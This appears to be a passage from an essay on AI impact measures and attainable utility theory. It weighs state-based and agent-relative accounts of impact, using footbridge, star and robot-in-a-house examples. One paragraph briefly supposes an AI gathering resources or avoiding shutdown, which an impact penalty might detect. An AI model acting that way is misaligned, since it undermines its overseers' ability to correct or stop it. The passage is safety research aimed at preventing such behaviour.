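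But if the description recorded the position of a pebble instead of the condition of the bridge, kicking the pebble irretrievably into the river would cause exactly the same fall. This kind of problem was Krakovna's main concern about impact measures. She argued that random goals in the real world would mostly be about things like heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. An AI can hardly move without changing these, so the penalty would not distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones.

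She considered hiding such details from the AI, but some hard-to-perceive details matter a lot, such as poisonous gas in a room. She preferred to give up the requirement that an impact measure contain no information about human values. It would be enough if designing one were easier than teaching an AI everything we value. Designers might choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about. Or the AI might learn from the state of the world it starts in, since a room full of unbroken vases suggests that people have been careful not to break them.

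Turner replied that the auxiliary goals he would give a real-world AI would reward what it observes, not the state of the world. If one goal rewarded the AI for seeing blue, painting one wall yellow would hardly reduce its attainable utility, because it could look somewhere else. This deals with the problem of air molecules, but demolishing a footbridge would also hardly reduce the AI's attainable utility, for the same reason.

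He also asked about using a single auxiliary goal, the AI's own survival. Krakovna agreed that her objection didn't apply, because this goal isn't random. It would be a reasonable way to detect an AI that was gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, but a flying AI survives equally well with or without the bridge. Random goals can detect the damage, but they give the same weight to trivial changes. Choosing a goal that tracks power avoids that problem but may mean the damage isn't detected. To penalise the loss of the bridge but not of the pebble, designers have to tell the AI something about what people need.

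### Whose attainable utility the penalty measures

Turner put a warning on Stavrianos's post that reward functions don't specify an AI's goals, and he later repeated it on his web page about *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. A network trained on a reward may pursue something else, or may have nothing we could easily describe as a goal.

This makes it harder to say what "the AI's own attainable utility" means. In theory, we keep the agent the same, give it the auxiliary goal and ask how well it would do. But as Filan pointed out, there is no obvious way to swap one goal for another in a trained network. Retraining it on the auxiliary reward would produce a different network with different abilities.

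Similarly, the penalty in the SafeLife experiments came from the second network, which had spent a million steps learning to pursue the auxiliary reward. The team then kept that network fixed while the main agent trained for another 3.9 million steps. The two could take the same actions in the same world, but they had learned different skills. If the main agent had discovered a way to move through the grid that made the auxiliary goal much easier, the penalty would still have measured what the second network could do without that discovery.

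## Whether impact remains a property of the world

When the nearby footbridge collapsed, the walker lost 5.28 of attainable utility and the flyer lost nothing. Turner concludes in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that impact happens to agents and not to the world itself, although it is natural to think that the size of a single collapse must be a fact about the bridge. A week earlier, Turner had written that impact is "in the eye of the beholder". That phrase could mean that the impact of the collapse depends on who the walker is and what it can do, or that it depends on what the walker thinks.

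### Stars nobody can reach

TurnTrout's best-known case against state-based impact is about distant stars. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. If impact were the amount by which the state of the world changes, larger changes would always be bigger deals.
2. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the world enormously.
3. It would not be a big deal to anyone.
4. So impact is not the amount by which the state of the world changes.

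Turner had earlier used a similar case against relative reachability, which penalises making states harder to reach. Suppose you must either rotate a huge, forever inaccessible shell of the universe by 180 degrees or ruin everything on Earth except what you need to survive. Every state you could have reached has the shell in its old position. After the rotation you can reach none of them, so relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum penalty. Almost anyone would say ruining the Earth has the greater impact.

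The third premise holds only if nobody cares how the stars are arranged. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that a distant constellation keeps its shape, with a discount factor of 0.9. Attainable utility includes rewards that the agent can't influence, so jumbling the stars lowers this agent's attainable utility from 10 to 0. The impact on us is zero because we are indifferent to the stars, not because they are far away. The state-based account still fails, because the same jumbling leaves most agents' attainable utility unchanged.

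State-based accounts also have trouble with events that change very little physically. In early 2018, Turner thought impact was closely related to changes in the identity of objects, as when a vase turns into a red vase. He later listed cases where his intuitions disagreed with this rule, including losing your keys, flunking an important test, having your heart broken and losing your sight.

TurnTrout accepts that something has to be physically different for an event to feel impactful, but adds that not every difference is impactful. The difference can be very small and may exist only in someone's brain. When people who grew up expecting the sun to explode learn that it won't, only their brains have changed. But if two worlds were physically identical, including the agents in them, each agent could achieve exactly as much in one as in the other. So the physical facts determine how large an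 impact is, provided that they include the facts about the agent.

Turner concedes that nobody had claimed that state-based measures explain our intuitions, and that their designers wanted a penalty that worked. Daniel Filan asked why one shouldn't do the same here, by looking for what situations in which an AI does damage have in common, instead of analysing the English word "impact". Turner replied that the intuitions are surprisingly clear-cut and lead naturally to what we want from a low-impact AI. He had also found that people who argue from test cases often have different problems in mind without realising it. This is a reasonable defence of his starting point, but it means that the example of the stars is evidence against an assumption about what impact is, and not directly against any particular penalty.

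### Learning what things are made of

A second argument concerns ontologies, which are accounts of what the world contains. Most people think of the world in terms of things like cars, friends and money, and some later learn about molecules. A state-based sense of impact would have to use either the person's current ontology or a fixed one, and TurnTrout argues that neither fits our experience.

If our sense of what matters relies on our current ontology, then confusion about what things are made of should confuse that sense too. TurnTrout asks readers to pretend that they have no idea what anything is made of, though they can still go about their day, and then to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus. He predicts that the bonus will feel as good as usual.

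If our sense of impact uses a fixed ontology, such as the positions of particles, it shouldn't change when we change our minds about what exists. But people who take physics seriously sometimes go through an ontological crisis, in which they conclude, for instance, that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner had one about two years before he wrote the post, and he vividly remembers being unsure what was a big deal. His sense of impact returned to normal when the crisis ended.

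Attainable utility theory can explain both cases. Learning about molecules doesn't usually change how well we can get what we want, while a crisis makes us unsure whether there is anything worth getting. Still, the only evidence is a prediction about readers' feelings and one person's memory. The bonus also seems compatible with a state-based account that counts familiar objects, since someone who knows nothing about atoms can still know what money is.

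A commenter called jollybard objected that concepts like "cat" and "vase" stay meaningful when our ontology changes because we translate them into the new one, so the state of the world remains well defined. Turner replied that this was a big part of his point.

Both can be right, because a translation can preserve the concept of a vase without settling how much a vase matters. A breeze moves far more particles than a falling vase does. Someone who switches to describing the world in particles, but still wants the broken vase to score higher than the breeze, has to keep the old weights as well as the old concepts, and those weights reflect what people care about. Jollybard ended up close to this view, suggesting that impact might not be very important unless one defines it as a change in utility.

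Kaj Sotala gave an example of people using what they care about to revise a concept. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". This was precise enough until the arrival of aeroplanes, when pilots would have needed permission from every landowner on their route. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala argued that people chose the new concept because it served the values they already had. Turner liked the idea but did not see how it could work during a crisis, when values seem undefined. Sotala thought that most crises leave our deepest values unchanged, because these are feelings, such as being safe or loved, and not beliefs about the outside world.

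### Letting the agent choose what counts

Ricardo Meneghin objected to the claim that jumbling the stars is a huge change. He argued that only an infinitely powerful computer could compare two complete descriptions of the universe. Real agents use a simplified picture of the world, in which a useful agent gives no weight to the air molecules it displaces as it moves. If an AI thinks humans matter so much to its goals that it may need to kill them, it must give them a lot of weight in its picture. Meneghin concluded that we could measure impact by how much this picture changes, and that this measure would automatically be useful.

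This is a good answer to the problem of air molecules, but it means impact no longer depends on states alone. The weights now come from the agent, so two agents with different goals would score the same event differently. The agent's weights are also the wrong ones for protecting people. An AI that can fly has no reason to include the footbridge in its model of the world, so it would not notice if the bridge collapsed.

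One could instead measure our ability to reach different states of the world, weighting each state by how much humans care about it. TurnTrout thinks this is just attainable utility theory "with extra steps". He argues that we want to preserve objects, or access to certain states, because of what they mean to us, and that the objects are not the reason we care about attainable utility. He thinks that if the theory had come first, nobody would have seen a reason to add anything about states to it.

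### The neutral planet

A harder case is the alien planet, described in the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, where joys and sufferings cancel out. The aliens may have lived long ago, or in another reality that we could only watch, so the news of their destruction changes neither our expected utility nor what we should do next. But the news still feels like a big deal to the commenter who proposed the case, so attainable utility seems to leave something out.

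The commenter explained the feeling of impact as a rough proxy for effects on our values and our ability to achieve them. The proxy works in ordinary life, but a contrived case can trigger the feeling without any such effect. The commenter also wondered whether the feeling tracks the value of information, which is how much we can expect knowing something to improve our choices. Because we rely on mental shortcuts, we might treat the destruction of a planet as important news even when we can't use that news.

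Turner treated this case, like the taxi driver's, as learning a fact without being affected by it. He added that readers might be looking for exceptions to a slightly different emotion from the one he meant, and that he could not easily clear this up without access to their feelings. That is honest, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, since anyone whose report contradicts it may have identified the wrong feeling. Turner later gave a 95% probability that the theory describes how people feel impacted, which seems high given this kind of evidence.

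Turner could have made a stronger reply. His definition allows the destruction to be momentous, because it had an enormous impact on the aliens, who can no longer achieve anything. An observer can recognise this without gaining or losing anything, just as a flyer can see that the collapsed bridge is a serious problem for the walker. This reply defends the claim that impact happens to agents, but not the claim that we feel impact only when our own prospects change.

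### Three views of what impact is

These arguments involve three views of impact. On the state view, an event's impact depends only on what the world was like before and after it. On the relational view, impact depends on the world and the agent together, just as a food can be edible for one species and poisonous for another. On the belief-relative view, it also depends on what the agent believes.

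Chocolate shows the difference between the last two. The Alignment Forum's entry *Mind Projection Fallacy* uses it as an example of something that has no tastiness of its own, because tastiness depends on who is eating. Whether chocolate is safe to eat also depends on who is eating, since it is poisonous to dogs. But it is poisonous to a dog whatever the dog believes, and a vet can determine this without knowing what the dog thinks.

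The table applies the three views to the stars and the footbridge, assuming that the walker and the flyer want only to cross the river.

| View | Unreachable stars jumbled | Bridge collapses, walker sees it | Bridge collapses, walker hasn't heard | Bridge collapses, flyer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | enormous | small | small | small |
| Relational | 0 | −5.28 | −5.28 | 0 |
| Belief-relative | 0 | −5.28 | 0 so far | 0 |

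The examples about deer, fish, walkers and flyers count against the state view, but they don't show which of the other views to adopt. Diamond, a critic of Yudkowsky's views on probability, makes a similar point about coin tosses. The probability we assign depends on what we know, but according to Diamond this shows only that probability is not an objective property of the coin. It could still be an objective property of a larger system that includes the throwing mechanism. Likewise, the walker's loss is not a property of the bridge alone, but it could be an objective property of the bridge, the river and the walker together.

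Different parts of Turner's work support each of the two remaining views. The formula $V^*_R(s)$ doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, which fits the relational view. But Turner also notes that an agent's attainable utility is relative to its beliefs, not necessarily to what could really happen. His account has to include beliefs to explain when people feel impacted, because the walker can't be upset about a collapse it hasn't heard of. Wentworth's dilemma about whether an AI should preserve people's expectations or the facts is in effect a choice between these two views.

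### Subjectively objective

TurnTrout says impact is "subjectively objective" because probability is. The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008). If you toss a coin and cover it, you give heads a probability of 1/2, while a friend who caught a glimpse might say 0.6. The coin has already landed, so these numbers describe what each of you knows, but you can't change them at will. A lottery ticket with a one in a hundred million chance of winning doesn't become a better bet because you want it to win, or because someone else is convinced it has a 90% chance.

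TurnTrout applies Yudkowsky's calculator comparison to attainable utility. A calculator uses its circuits to answer 2 + 3, but the question is about numbers. If a cosmic ray made it display 6, two apples and three apples would still be five apples. Similarly, we work out in our heads how well we can get what we want, but the question isn't about what is in our heads.

TurnTrout also writes that the theory avoids the mind projection fallacy, the physicist E. T. Jaynes's name for mistaking features of one's own mind for features of the world. Yudkowsky's essay *Mind Projection Fallacy* illustrates it with old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and presumably never asked whether an alien would be attracted to her. Treating the size of an event as a property of the event would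 be the same mistake.

Suppose two walkers want to cross a river, and the footbridge fell down last night. The first walker is sure the bridge is still standing and estimates their attainable utility at 8.10. The second has heard a rumour and gives a 60% chance that the bridge is gone, so their estimate is $0.4 \times 8.10 + 0.6 \times 2.82 \approx 4.93$. Before they set out, both learn the truth, and both estimates drop to 2.82. The news has an impact of −5.28 on the first walker and −2.11 on the second. Neither can reduce their loss by refusing to believe the news, because the bridge would still be down.

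In this example the belief-relative view depends on the relational one. The first walker's estimate of 8.10 was wrong, and it could only be wrong because there was a right answer, 2.82, that the walker didn't know. On the relational view, the collapse lowered each walker's attainable utility by 5.28 during the night.

When chance is involved, it is less clear that there is a right answer. The household robot in the hall had an expected total of 7.55 when the study door had a one in four chance of jamming. Someone who had inspected the lock and found it sound would put the total at 8.10, and someone who had found a fatal crack in it would put it at 5.90. Jaynes, in *Probability Theory as Logic*, argues that probabilities need not correspond to any physical tendency and are better understood as logical inferences about individual cases. If so, each of the three figures depends on somebody's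 information as well as on the door and the robot. If Diamond is right, the lock's mechanism might determine the true probability, and the relational view would still hold unchanged.

Yudkowsky reports that Jaynes advised people always to write the probability of $A$ as $P(A \mid I)$, where $I$ is the information they started with, instead of a bare $P(A)$. The same reasoning supports writing $\mathrm{AU}(A,R,s,h)$ instead of a bare $V^*_R(s)$.

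### Recovering a map from a table of abilities

Turner suggests that we normally think first about the state of the world and then about what we can do with it, and that we could reverse the order. A theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* supports this for worlds with a finite number of states, where taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Anyone who knows the optimal value of every state for every goal can work out which states lead to which. The reverse is also true, because the optimal values follow from the goal and the transitions between states.

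Turner set his readers a puzzle about a world with three states, pictured here as places in a house. A robot can stay in the hall or roll down one step to a landing. The landing is too narrow to stop on, so from there the robot must either climb back up to the hall or roll down a flight of stairs into the cellar. It can't climb the flight, so it can never leave the cellar. The discount factor is 0.75. The table gives the robot's attainable utility for three goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for every time step spent in one of the places.

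| Robot is in | Goal: hall | Goal: landing | Goal: cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 4 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| Landing | 3 | 2.29 | 3 |
| Cellar | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Now suppose we have only this table, and know neither the layout of the house nor the discount factor. We can recover both:

1. When the goal is the hall, the best place to be other than the hall itself is the landing. It must be one step away, because any route to the hall has to pass through some place that is one step away, and no place further off could be worth more. So the discount factor is $3/4 = 0.75$. (The thesis prints this ratio upside down.)
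2. If the robot can stay in a place, being there is worth $1/(1-0.75) = 4$ when that place is the goal. This is true of the hall and the cellar but not of the landing. The landing's 2.29 is $1/(1-0.75^2)$, which means that the robot has to leave and can be back after two steps.
3. A place leads directly to the goal if its value is exactly 0.75 times the goal's own. This gives routes from the landing to the hall, from the hall to the landing and from the landing to the cellar.
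4. When the goal is the cellar, the hall is worth $0.75^2 \times 4 = 2.25$, so it is two steps away and has no direct route there. The zeros in the bottom row show that nothing leads out of the cellar.

The general rule is that if an agent is $d$ steps from its goal $g$, and needs $k$ steps to return to $g$ after leaving it (or $k = 1$ if it can stay), its attainable utility is

$$V^*_g(s) = \frac{\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma^{k}}.$$

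So the table is a chart of distances, like the ones in road atlases, which is why we can reconstruct the roads from it. As the thesis points out, we need the values for only one goal per place, out of infinitely many possible goals.

We need to know which goal each value belongs to. With a discount factor of 0.5, a state with a value of 1.5 might give a reward of 1 and lead to a state with a value of 1, or it might give a reward of 0.8 and lead to a state with a value of 1.4. Someone who knew only how well an agent could do, but not its goal, could not tell these cases apart.

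The theorem can also fail when actions can have random outcomes. Suppose an agent can go to either of two rooms, or use a chute that drops it into one of them at random. For any goal, going straight to the better room is at least as good as using the chute. Removing the chute would therefore leave every optimal value the same, so no one could tell from these values whether the chute exists.

The theorem recovers the pattern of routes but not the names of the places or anything else about them. Suppose we also recorded whether the unreachable stars were jumbled. The six resulting states would form two identical copies of the house with no route between them. We could recover both copies with the theorem, but we couldn't tell from the pattern of routes which one had the jumbled stars.

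### One house, three maps

The theorem shows that attainable utility and the "world" determine each other, but this "world" consists of the places one agent can go and the moves it can make. Attainable utility therefore still depends on the agent. We would get different maps from two more robots in the same house, one too weak to climb a single step and the other strong enough to climb the whole flight by gripping a handrail.

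| Robot | Landing to hall? | Cellar to landing? | AU on the landing for being in the hall | AU in the cellar for being in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't climb | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Climbs one step | yes | no | 3 | 0 |
| Climbs the flight | yes | yes | 3 | 2.25 |

If someone removes the handrail, the strongest robot's map loses the route out of the cellar, and the robot's attainable utility in the cellar for being in the hall falls from 2.25 to 0. The other two robots' maps stay the same. Impact therefore still depends on the agent, as it did at the river. The theorem doesn't remove this dependence because its definition of the environment includes the agent's actions.

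Each map shows what one robot can do in the house, which is not a full description of the house. The middle robot's map shows that it can't leave the cellar, but not whether the robot is a poor climber or the steps are missing. The strongest robot's map includes every route that the others can take, but doesn't show which routes those are. Similarly, a flying AI would register the footbridge's collapse if it had the goal of keeping the bridge standing, but even a complete table of its abilities would not show how much harder it had become to cross the river on foot.

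The same problem arises when robots differ only in what they know. Suppose a fourth robot has the same body as the middle one but has never discovered that the landing leads to the cellar, and isn't looking for new routes. If we calculate its attainable utility from its beliefs, its value for the goal of being in the cellar is 0 from both the hall and the landing. The map we recover from its table has no way into the cellar, so it shows the house as the robot believes it to be. To learn the house's real layout from tables like these, we would need to know what each robot's body can do and what it has failed to notice.
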